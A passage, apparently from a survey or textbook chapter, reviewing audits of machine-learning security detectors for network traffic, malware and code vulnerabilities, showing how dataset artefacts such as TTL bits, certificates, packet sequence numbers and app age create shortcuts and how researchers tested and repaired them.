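| Malicious, with stamp | 100 | 25 |
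| Malicious, without stamp | 4,900 | 0.51 |

The stamp would then no longer predict the label. But 100 malicious files would carry as much weight as 4,500 benign ones, so if many of those 100 came from one malware family, traits specific to that family could become the next shortcut. Developers can also generate the missing examples. Drichel and Meyer considered generating malicious names of varied lengths, but decided against it because cleaning the data had already made the two classes more similar in length. They noted that generating names might also require duplicating benign ones.

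Collecting new examples is better than reweighting existing ones when researchers can do it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) presents a system for collecting traffic in several networks. Developers using it train a detector, use explanations to look for problems, and collect more data to address them. The new data need to include both classes, or they may create a new shortcut, as Akhi's encoded attacks did.

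### Constraining the training

Developers can leave the data as they are and change what training rewards. Drichel and Meyer list changes to the loss function, additional penalties and different learning rates as options, but do not test them. One possible penalty compares each input *x* with a copy *x′* in which only the suspected feature has changed:

total loss = prediction error + λ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)]²

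If a malicious file scores 0.9 without the stamp and 0.3 with it, the penalty is 0.36λ. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the two scores equal and less on accuracy on the collected data. The penalty covers only the changes that developers think to include, so the detector could still rely on the installer's other traces. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes automatically, but its protection also depends on which changes the search can find.

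### Auditing the repaired detector

A repaired detector may rely on features that the original barely used. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites research in which reducing one shortcut increased the model's dependence on others. In the invented malware case, the detector trained without the stamp still relied on the installer's other traces, so an audit that checked only for the stamp would have passed it.

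Results can also vary between training runs. Drichel and colleagues trained five versions of their hardened detector the same way on different parts of the data, and two were noticeably more vulnerable to certain attacks than the other three. They recommend retesting every hardened model. The new audit should therefore examine the exact model that will be deployed, starting with a fresh ranking of its features.

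The repaired detector also needs to be tested on data that was not used in the repair. If the auditor used the 1,000 new files to decide which installer traces to hide, the 88% accuracy on those files is not an independent result, and the detector needs a new test collection.

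## Audits of network traffic detectors

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to several published detectors besides the VPN classifier. They followed three of these audits, all from 2022, with tests on altered or newly collected traffic. The results suggest how well an extracted tree predicts a detector's behaviour outside its training data. More recent studies have examined larger models pretrained on unlabelled traffic.

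Two of the three detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. It describes each connection by 78 ready-made features, such as its duration and the average gap between packets. Researchers have relied on it heavily. The paper that introduced it had 4,209 citations by the end of 2024, according to Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*

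### The Heartbleed detector

A Heartbleed attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server pads its reply to the stated length with data from its memory.

Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on three quarters of CIC-IDS-2017 and reproduced the near-perfect scores that others had published. However, the test quarter included 680,000 connections from a denial-of-service flood but only three from Heartbleed attacks, so the whole dataset must have about a dozen Heartbleed connections. A perfect score on three attacks means little, since a detector that catches only 40% of Heartbleed attacks would have a 6% chance of catching all three.

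The researchers then balanced the training data by oversampling, which copies records from the rare classes, and retrained the forest. Copying gives Heartbleed more weight but adds no variety, so any feature that happened to separate its few connections from the rest still did so perfectly.

The full extracted tree had 899 nodes. When the tree was pruned to its top three branches, the first split labelled traffic as Heartbleed whenever the largest packet in the server's replies exceeded about 12,000 bytes. The next two splits identified password-guessing attacks by destination port alone, which Jacobs and colleagues considered a likely shortcut.

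The Heartbleed rule fits how the attack works. Jacobs and colleagues then removed the feature it uses and found that the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the recorded connections had stayed open between messages.

In the 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the leak, the total time between packets was much shorter, but the largest replies were about as big as before. The forest missed them all, and its F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1.000 to 0.

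### Why the tree did not predict the failure

This result shows a serious weakness in the forest, but it also counts against the tree. The tree's top rule depends only on reply size, which had hardly changed, so the tree should have caught most or all of the new attacks. Although its fidelity was 0.99 on the original data, it probably disagreed with the forest on nearly all of the new attacks. Jacobs and colleagues do not report how the tree classified them, so this is an inference from its top rule.

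The likely reason is the same as in the toy detector with three copies of one signal. If 30 of a forest's 100 trees detect Heartbleed by reply size and the other 70 by features that depend on the open connection, a surrogate that uses only reply size will match the forest's predictions on the recorded attacks but not on the new ones.

The second feature, found by removing the first and looking again, was more informative than the original tree. But the test does not prove that the forest relied on the time between packets, because closing a connection early can also change its duration and number of packets. An auditor could separate these possibilities by changing one of these features at a time in the recorded attacks.

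### Time-to-live bits in an intrusion detector

nPrintML, the second detector, reads the individual header bits of a connection's first five packets, for a total of 4,480 features. Each feature is 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet does not have that bit. The model's F1 score on CIC-IDS-2017 was 0.999, and the extracted tree had a fidelity of 0.999.

The tree's top splits used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a number that each router on a packet's path reduces by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. The dataset's creators launched the attacks from outside the network and generated the benign traffic inside it. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, which starts the TTL at 64, while the flood came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128. The table shows why two bits can be enough, assuming that outside packets cross one router.

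| Sender | TTL when recorded | In binary | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, inside | 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| Windows, inside | 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Linux, outside | 63 | 00111111 | 0 | 1 |
| Windows, outside | 127 | 01111111 | 1 | 1 |

The third bit separates outside senders from inside ones, and the second bit then separates the flood from the other attacks. Neither bit reflects what an attack does. Deleting the TTL would not have fixed the problem, because the model did almost as well when retrained on the TCP options alone.

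They then tested the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from their university campus. They labeled the traffic with Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system, and counted connections that raised no alert as benign.

| Class | Connections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
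| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

The tree helps explain the port scans. One branch identified them by a −1 in place of the second packet's data, which means there was no second packet. Most scans in nPrintML's training data had only one packet, but most of those on campus had a second, which attackers send to avoid triggering a defence against floods.

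The table also supports this explanation. Its figures imply that the model labelled about 1,630 connections as port scans, of which only about 195 were. The model mislabelled too few benign connections to account for the rest, so it must have labelled more than 1,100 of the 1,344 denial-of-service connections as port scans. That would make sense if many of those connections had only one packet, but Jacobs and colleagues do not report their lengths.

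The campus test changed the network, the attacks and the labelling method at once, so the score of 0.282 shows that the model failed there but not how much the TTL contributed to the failure.

### Traffic volume in an anomaly detector

The third audit examined Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from autoencoders. For each packet, Kitsune calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, and produces an anomaly score. The audit used a two-hour recording of traffic from nine internet-connected devices. The last 50 minutes included an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over such devices and uses them to flood other targets. Harmless packets scored up to about 6.9 and attack packets up to 14.

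A tree with three branches had a fidelity of 0.94, meaning it explained 94% of the variation in Kitsune's scores. Both of its splits used the number of packets a device had sent, one over the last minute and the other over the last 1.5 seconds. During the attack, infected devices searched the local network with a burst of requests, which raised the packet rate to about six times its normal level. Arp and colleagues had already found that a simple boxplot method performed almost as well as Kitsune on this recording.

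Jacobs and colleagues tested the tree by spacing out those requests. In three altered recordings, they capped the packet rate at random values of 10 to 50, 30 to 70, and 50 to 90 packets per second. The scores fell with the packet rate, eventually into the range of harmless traffic. This tree therefore predicted the detector's behaviour much better than the Heartbleed tree had.

High traffic volume is a reliable sign of a flood, but a device can search for new victims slowly, without producing much traffic. Jacobs and colleagues limit their conclusion to this use of Kitsune and say that Kitsune might detect other attacks well if it were trained on more realistic data.

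### Consequences for work on CIC-IDS-2017

Several studies of rule extraction, including those by Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, also used CIC-IDS-2017. Their high scores do not show that the detectors avoided the dataset's artefacts. Correcting the public dataset would not solve every problem, because the single-packet scans appeared only in the version that nPrintML's developers prepared, not in the original recordings.

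Willinger and colleagues, who include most of the team behind Trustee, reviewed nine models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. All had reproducible F1 scores close to 1. The reviewers call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it makes decisions, and they judged none of the nine credible. They traced every fault to the training data. They chose the papers informally and left out many others that used CIC-IDS-2017, so their results can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole field.

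### Pre-trained traffic models

Two of the nine models, ET-BERT and YaTC, belong to a newer type that trains in two stages. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled traffic, typically by filling in bytes that the developers have hidden. In the second stage, it uses labelled examples to learn a specific task, such as recognising malware or identifying which website a user is visiting. ET-BERT treats packets like text, and YaTC treats them like images.

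Developers hoped pre-training would teach these models general facts about traffic. Some also claimed the models could find patterns in encrypted content, which is surprising because good encryption should make content look random.

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the models' success to how researchers had split the data. Earlier studies of single-packet classification had divided the packets at random, so packets from the same connection appeared in both the training and test sets. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point. Packets from one connection therefore have similar sequence numbers, and often similar timestamps. A model can use these to match a test packet to a connection in the training set, then assign it that connection's label.

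The fix is to keep each connection entirely in one set. The table shows accuracy at identifying 120 websites.

| Model | Single packets, random split | Single packets, connections kept together | Several packets per connection, kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 55.3% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 77.3% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 78.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 71.4% |
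| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 90.8% |

The large drop between the first two columns overstates the effect of the leak, because Zhao, Dettori and colleagues also cut every class in the stricter test's training data to the size of the smallest. In addition, YaTC, NetMamba and netFound take several packets from a connection as input, so the single-packet tests gave them copies of the same packet. The last column shows that they do much better with the kind of input they were designed for.

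Splitting the data by connection does not remove every artefact. All five models still scored at least 97.6% at separating malware from benign traffic in another dataset, even when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the pre-trained model. The task may be easy, or something about the recording may mark every malicious connection, in which case the mark appears in both the training and test sets.

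### Testing which fields ET-BERT used

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues tested the suspected shortcut directly by randomising the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps. They did this for ET-BERT on the 120 websites, with packets split at random.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% |
| Fields randomised in the test packets only | 19.5% |
| Fields randomised in both training and test packets | 52.2% |
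| No pre-training | 97.1% |

The second row is strong evidence that the trained model relied on these fields. They can hold almost any value, so the altered packets were still fairly realistic. The retrained model in the third row used weaker signals elsewhere in the packets. The last row suggests that pre-training contributed almost nothing to the original score.

The team also ranked features for a random forest, but not for ET-BERT. When the forest had access to addresses, parts of them ranked highest and it was 98.9% accurate. Without addresses, it was still 92.6% accurate and relied partly on sequence and acknowledgement numbers. Masking showed that ET-BERT used some of the shortcuts that the ranking had identified in the data.

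Clusters of packets from the same website in ET-BERT's internal representation could have been mistaken for evidence of learning, because a model that groups packets by connection would produce them too. Before ET-BERT trained on the websites, 71% of packets had no packet from the same website among their five nearest neighbours in that representation. Afterwards, all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets.

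Zhao, Dettori and colleagues propose their own model, Pcap-Encoder, which learns to read packet headers. It reached 77.3% on single packets under the stricter split, but it depends heavily on addresses. With the pre-trained part fixed, removing addresses cut its F1 score from 63.7% to 13.0%. Addresses help recognise websites only as long as the sites keep them.

### Masking fields and retraining

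In *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 masking experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC, retraining the model each time. They used ten classes from each of two datasets with modern encryption, including CipherSpectrum, which they collected themselves.

With the models' original data preparation, randomising all the suspect fields reduced average accuracy from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC. In separate experiments with 12 ways of preparing the data, addresses and ports mattered most. Randomising them reduced average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC.

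The other fields could partly replace one another. The results below are for ET-BERT on single packets from one dataset, with addresses and ports already randomised.

| Other fields randomised | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, packet ID and checksum | 0.96 |
| Timestamps and other TCP options, and window size | 0.94 |
| All of these | 0.83 |

Testing both groups together showed a drop of 14 points, but an auditor who tested each group separately would have seen drops of one and three points and might have dismissed both.

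Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested the claim about encrypted content. They removed everything except the encrypted bytes from the input, then replaced those bytes with either random bytes or one repeated value. They averaged the results over 12 experiments for each model.

| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted content | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Random bytes of the same length | 0.12 | 0.30 |
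| One repeated byte, same length | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Random guessing would score 0.10. ET-BERT learned almost nothing, and YaTC scored as well with random bytes as with real content. YaTC was evidently using the length, which is easier to detect when every byte is the same.

Older datasets had made the claim look more plausible than it was. Wickramasinghe and colleagues classed 98.9% of the sessions in a popular VPN dataset and 94.7% of those in a malware dataset as unencrypted. They looked for a few standard encryption protocols, so they may have missed traffic encrypted in other ways, but much of the "encrypted traffic" in earlier studies was probably readable.

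Newer work has started to use stricter tests. *ProtoTab* (2026) keeps each connection whole when it splits the data. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes the server name for every method it compares on CipherSpectrum and two other datasets. Removing the server name is sensible but not enough, since masking it lowered ET-BERT's score by only about one point and YaTC's by six in experiments by Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

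### The Trustee group's follow-up

Members of the Trustee group have since built their own pre-trained model, *netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023). In a revised version of the paper, they corrected two datasets and compared four models on them. In the first dataset, which is used to identify mobile apps, each app had distinctive timestamps in the TCP options, so they removed that field. In the second, they split the long Heartbleed connections between attacks.

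| Model | Apps, original | Apps, corrected | Heartbleed, original | Heartbleed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 99.8% | 32.8% | 99.99% | 0.0% |
| YaTC | 99.7% | 63.5% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 97.2% | 87.0% | 99.99% | 0.0% |
| netFound | 65.4% | 65.4% | 99.98% | 99.98% |

Three much larger models failed in the same way as the 2022 random forest, which suggests that the open connections are an easy shortcut for many kinds of model. netFound's perfect result needs independent confirmation because its developers ran the test and the dataset has very few Heartbleed connections. On the corrected app data, Pcap-Encoder outperformed netFound by more than 20 points.

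In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal representations before the models had learned any specific task. They turned each connection into a list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between random pairs, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average across four models was 0.86, so the models represented very different connections in much the same way. The researchers also replaced header fields with other valid values to see which fields changed the representation.

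The representations depended on packet content, even though that content is often encrypted or missing in practice. This is a useful warning, but it is not enough by itself to identify a shortcut, because a field is a shortcut only in relation to a label, and these models had not yet been trained on labels.

### Ranking features and checking them on other data

*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) combines global explanation with retraining. The method needs a second labelled dataset that resembles the setting where the detector will operate.

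1. Train a model and rank its features by importance.
2. Take the top five and retrain the model without each one in turn.
3. Permanently remove the feature whose absence most improves accuracy on the second dataset, or harms it least.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that performed best on the second dataset.

They tested random forests on later traffic from the same recordings, both unmodified and with altered addresses and timestamps. The table gives F1 scores on data that the method had not used to choose features.

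| Task | Original test | Later traffic, before → after | Later, altered traffic, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of VPN traffic | 53.9% | 22.7% → 40.1% | 11.4% → 36.4% |
| Apps, a month apart | 66.5% | 54.7% → 58.9% | 17.3% → 26.5% |
| Apps, new versions | 70.5% | 58.7% → 58.9% | 16.6% → 28.5% |
| 120 websites | 61.4% | 59.4% → 59.4% | 9.5% → 20.5% |

For websites, the method found no features worth removing when the addresses stayed the same, but removing features more than doubled the score when the addresses changed. Whether an address is a shortcut therefore depends on where the detector will run.

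The ranking also revealed a previously unreported shortcut. In the app datasets, the TCP checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, was the same for every packet in a connection. The recording devices had left the calculation to their network hardware, so the captured values were wrong and could serve as connection identifiers. The researchers had recorded the apps one after another, which helped the forest link those identifiers to apps.

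This is the best evidence from these traffic studies that a global ranking can reveal an unexpected shortcut, but the ranking was not enough on its own. The team could identify the checksum as harmful only because they had recalculated it when they altered the addresses. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test somewhat circular, since the altered data mostly expose shortcuts in fields they already knew to change. Their method also removes one feature at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields.

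## Audits of malware and vulnerability detectors

A malware detector usually reads a program file without running it. Much of that file would look the same whether or not the program was malicious, so an auditor has to know what each part is for before judging whether a detector should rely on it.

### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, which has these main parts:

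| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | Compatibility with very old systems |
| Main headers and section table | Instructions for loading the program |
| Sections | Compiled code, usually in a section called .text, plus data, text and images |
| Slack bytes | Padding that the compiler leaves between sections to align them |
| Overlay | Anything after the last section, often including a digital signature |

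Packing compresses a program's code, which raises the file's entropy (a measure of randomness) and hides readable text and traces of the compiler. A detector that never runs the file cannot analyze the code inside. Many detectors use the presence of each n-gram, a short sequence of bytes or instructions, as a feature.

### Packed programs and signed programs

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, asked whether malware detectors learn to recognise malicious behaviour or only packing. They built six datasets of 8,792 files each from a collection of 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones, with 56,526 features per file. Half of each dataset was packed malware, and only the mix of packed and unpacked benign files changed. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how well a detector would do if it labelled every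 packed file malicious.

| Setting | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Accuracy of "packed means malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | 90% |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | 70% |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | 60% |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | 50% |

For each setting, they drew five samples, trained TabNet (a neural network for tabular data) on each, and used Trustee to extract a decision tree from each network. Every network was more than 90% accurate. They then looked up each tree's most important features in actual files, counted how often each feature occurred in packed and unpacked files, and judged with security experts whether the feature reflected what a program does.

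In the first setting, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files, but in at most 373 of the packed malicious ones. The string is four machine instructions read as text. Mohammed and Zhang traced it to Microsoft's compiler, and packing hides it.

Once the benign half included packed files, the top features were mostly byte sequences from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. In one run of the third setting, the top sequence occurred in 63% of benign files and 4% of malicious ones. Certificate sequences still made up most of the top features in the sixth setting, where every file was packed, so packing could not separate the classes.

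Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour, but they don't show how they counted. They treat instruction sequences as behaviour, and these fill 13 of the 45 places (29%) in the top-three lists they print for three of the settings. Weighted by importance, those 13 account for about 15% of the total, which is closer to the 10–15% that their estimate implies.

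The 85–90% estimate also depends on what counts as behaviour, so it does not measure how many features were shortcuts. "QQSV" is a sequence of instructions, and it would have counted as behaviour if the dataset had recorded it as an instruction n-gram instead of a string. Certificates are debatable too, because Coull and Gardner listed the presence of a certificate among the features that human experts choose. If malware authors sign their programs less often, a missing signature reflects attackers' habits rather than an accident of data collection.

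The experiment also had no unpacked malware. In the first five settings, every unpacked file was benign, so a detector could learn to label all unpacked files benign without making errors. The results therefore don't show whether these detectors would catch unpacked malware.

Each tree describes the detector over a whole dataset, so the evidence is global, but it is indirect. Mohammed and Zhang do not report how closely their trees match the detector, and they did not remove or alter any feature to see whether the detector's verdicts changed. With 56,526 features available, a tree could easily split on a substitute for the feature the network used. All five runs in the first setting also used the same 4,396 benign files, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

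They repeated the experiment with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and again found that the most important features were mainly certificates. But for the first setting, their XGBoost table lists the same five features as the TabNet table, with importance scores identical to three decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, so that part of the comparison adds no evidence.

They also trained XGBoost on EMBER, another dataset of Windows programs, and list the trees from three runs. The first tree used only a byte-entropy value. The second used only whether the program imports GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. The third used the count of web addresses and the frequency of one byte value. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the detector relies on a single feature rather than combining several. But a tree that uses only GetDC is unlikely to match a detector that is more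 than 95% accurate. The trees may have imitated the detector poorly, which a fidelity score would have measured.

### Padding between sections

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, measured how much weight detectors give to parts of a file that should not matter. They examined two neural networks that read raw bytes and had been trained on EMBER. MalConv reads the first megabyte of a file, and BBDNN, the design that Coull and Gardner studied, reads the first 100 kilobytes.

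The researchers chose 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven families, and 210 benign ones from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. For each file, they used Integrated Gradients to give every byte an attribution relative to an empty file. They then squared the attributions, added them up within each region and divided by the total for the file:

region's share = Σ (attributions in the region)² / Σ (all attributions)²

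The table gives the average shares. The "code" column is the first executable section, because malware often renames or removes the usual .text section.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 0% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 0% |

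Perasso and colleagues score each network by subtracting the shares of the three irrelevant regions from the share of the code. Both average scores were positive, 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, so the code mattered more overall. However, the results differed greatly between the classes. On benign files alone, BBDNN's code share exceeded the other three by only about 5 percentage points.

These shares are aggregated local evidence, because they average explanations of 420 individual files. They suggest but don't establish that both networks use padding as a sign of benign software. All the benign files came from one folder of one operating system, and Microsoft's files may have unusual amounts of padding. Larger regions also tend to receive larger shares, and Perasso and colleagues did not adjust for size. The zeros for the overlay are hard to interpret because 283 of the 420 files were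 too long for BBDNN to read to the end, and 100 were too long for MalConv.

An intervention test would be easy here because programs do not use their slack bytes. An auditor could copy the padding from malicious files into benign ones of similar layout and count how many verdicts change. The altered files would still work, so the test would avoid the usual problem of running a detector on impossible inputs.

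### The age and origin of Android apps

Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, tested what happens when the malware in a dataset is older or newer than the benign apps. They found six published detectors whose datasets had this mismatch, all with malware older than the benign apps. The mismatch happens easily because researchers rarely update malware collections, while app stores always offer recent software.

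They took 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from AndroZoo, dated 2010 to 2020, and built five balanced datasets from them. Their main detector was Drebin, a linear model whose features include permissions, app components and calls to Android functions. For each test app, they multiplied every feature's weight by its value, ranked the features by the result, and checked whether the top ten included one that Android had added or removed during the decade. They counted discouraged features as removed.

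| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Added feature in top ten (malware / benign) | Removed feature in top ten (malware / benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% / 49% | 83% / 37% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% / 11% | 90% / 37% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% / 67% | 35% / 16% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% / 10% | 30% / 43% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% / 90% | 84% / 25% |

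The added features expose the shortcut because they figured prominently in the explanations for whichever class was newer, malware or benign apps. For example, the component that displays Google's mobile advertisements, which dates from 2013, was a strong sign of malware in the fourth dataset and of benign software in the fifth.

The removed features are less informative because they appear far more often in explanations for malware even when both classes date from 2018 to 2020. Some may reflect real behaviour, such as reading a phone's unique identifier. An auditor who examined only the fifth dataset could have mistaken this ordinary difference between the classes for an effect of age.

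Liu and colleagues then tested each of the two mismatched detectors on the other's dataset, where the ages of the malware and benign apps were reversed. Accuracy fell from 99% to 14% for the detector trained on old malware, and to 9% for the one trained on new malware. Guessing would have scored 50%. The detectors did far worse because they were mostly labelling apps by age, and the link between age and malware was now reversed. The explanations aggregate local evidence, but this test covers the whole detector and is the most convincing result in any of these malware audits.

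An app's features can also indicate which market it came from. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a condensed version of their earlier study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. When they replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, Drebin's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, and that of a second detector, Opseqs, from 88.3% to 73.4%.

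The address play.google.com was among Drebin's five strongest signs of a benign app. This is global evidence of a shortcut, because Drebin is a linear model and its weights apply to every input. The lower detection rates for malware from Google Play are weaker evidence, since malware that got into the store may be harder to recognise anyway. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every eleven apps were benign.

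### Faults in recorded behaviour

Some detectors avoid the difficulty of packed code by running each program and recording what it does. Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues found that these recordings can also contain artefacts, in *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*. They used a Windows tool that logs events such as opening a file or reading a setting from the registry, the system's settings database. Their first dataset covered 700 malicious and 699 benign programs, and their second covered 148 scripts of each kind.

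They found one artefact by reading the logs. They had run the malware in a virtual machine and the benign programs on ordinary computers, and the disk number differed between the two. They therefore discarded file names and memory addresses, and trained a random forest only on how often each type of event occurred.

The forest was still 100% accurate on the first dataset. A global SHAP ranking showed that it relied on file and registry events. Local explanations of benign programs showed that it did so because their counts of these events were all zero. Real programs open files constantly, so the logs had to be incomplete. The logging tool had been overwriting old events before it could save them. The global ranking alone would not have revealed this logging error, because file and registry activity is a reasonable basis for detecting malware.

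The second dataset also gave 100% accuracy, and the top four features were again file events. Gwak and colleagues recorded the scripts again, running both classes in the same set of varied environments. The average counts changed greatly.

| File event | First recording (benign / malicious) | Second recording (benign / malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Query extended attributes | 78.9 / 1.5 | 4.4 / 6.4 |
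| File system control | 235 / 23.4 | 34.7 / 35.6 |
| Query security information | 293 / 31.8 | 46.4 / 48.2 |
| Create a file name | 244 / 33.2 | 51.9 / 151 |

Accuracy fell to 85%. Here the explanations led the team to a fault, and new data confirmed it.

The repair of the first dataset is less convincing. After the team fixed the logging and recorded the benign programs again, accuracy was still 99.6%. They don't report moving the malware out of the virtual machine or the benign programs into it. The forest's top 11 features also included all four file events that had revealed the environment in the second dataset. The repaired detector may therefore still be recognising the virtual machine.

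Local explanations also helped the team find doubtful labels. Of the scripts labeled malicious that the forest classified as benign, one only prints a sentence and another clears the system's event logs, which administrators also do. The team removed such scripts from the training data. Removing clearly mislabeled scripts is reasonable, but removing ambiguous ones because the detector misclassified them could inflate its later scores.

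### What a vulnerability detector attended to

Vulnerability detectors look for security flaws in non-malicious source code. In their 2024 article, Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, one of the detectors that Warnecke and colleagues had studied. They trained it on 39,757 code snippets, 26% of which mishandled buffers, the areas of memory that hold data. VulDeePecker replaces variable names and numbers with generic labels and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens.

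Arp and colleagues used LRP to find the ten most important tokens in each snippet. Brackets and commas were among the most important throughout the data, although they are common in both safe and vulnerable code. The generic labels that replaced numbers were also among the most important. Many of these labels replaced buffer sizes, so the detector lacked information that matters for deciding whether data will fit in a buffer.

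This is aggregated local evidence. To support it, the team compared VulDeePecker with a linear model whose only input was which sequences of one to three tokens appeared in a snippet.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Flaws found at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1.2 million | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |

The linear model found more flaws than VulDeePecker, so a model can do well on this dataset without using the order in which longer stretches of code run. Arp and colleagues infer that VulDeePecker probably just combines special tokens too. That is plausible, but they did not change the tokens to see whether its predictions changed.

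They did run such a test on a related task, identifying the author of a program. Their data came from a programming contest in which people reused personal templates, often with code that the program never ran. When they removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. After retraining on cleaned code, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The methods had relied on the templates, but the remaining code showed enough personal style for them to use instead. The test measures the detectors' overall behaviour and needs no explanation method.

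### Word counts and code metrics

Most vulnerability detectors classify one function at a time. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that 88% of 81 papers from leading venues defined the task this way. But whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the code that calls it. One example function divides by a number it receives, which is a flaw only if another part of the program can pass it a zero. In the popular datasets they examined, more than 90% of functions could not be classified without such context.

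Detectors score well, and so did a boosted-tree model that Risse and colleagues trained only on word counts. That model's score is evidence about the data, as are the results of the one-feature rules used to screen network traffic.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) described each function by 23 simple counts, such as its number of loops, local variables and memory allocations, and trained a classifier on these alone. They tested it on data from PrimeVul, a collection of about 224,500 functions, fewer than 3% of which are vulnerable.

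| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model tested | 20.7% |
| The 23 code metrics | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6% |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

A single metric was enough to reach over 90% of the language models' performance. Equal scores can come from different methods, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further tests. Adding the metrics to the language models did not improve them, which suggests that the models already had that information. When they changed a metric's value, the models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. This intervention test provides global evidence that the models rely on the metrics, and it is much stronger evidence than the matching scores. The evidence comes from small or older models, though, so it is a weak guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

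Relying on a metric is not always a shortcut. Longer and more complicated functions offer more opportunities for mistakes, so complexity may remain a weak but real sign of vulnerability in deployment. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) warns against inferring too much from length. A detector may do worse on long functions because it handles long inputs badly, because length correlates with the label in the dataset, or because it actually uses length as evidence. Each of these explanations needs a separate test.

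Results on other projects suggest that some useful signals are specific to one codebase. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports that a simple detector had an average precision of 0.642 on a random split but only about 0.43 to 0.44 across projects. Its word features were sensitive to renamed variables, while its code metrics were more stable. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) similarly proposes that detectors that fail on another programming language have memorised surface cues.

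### Functions before and after a patch

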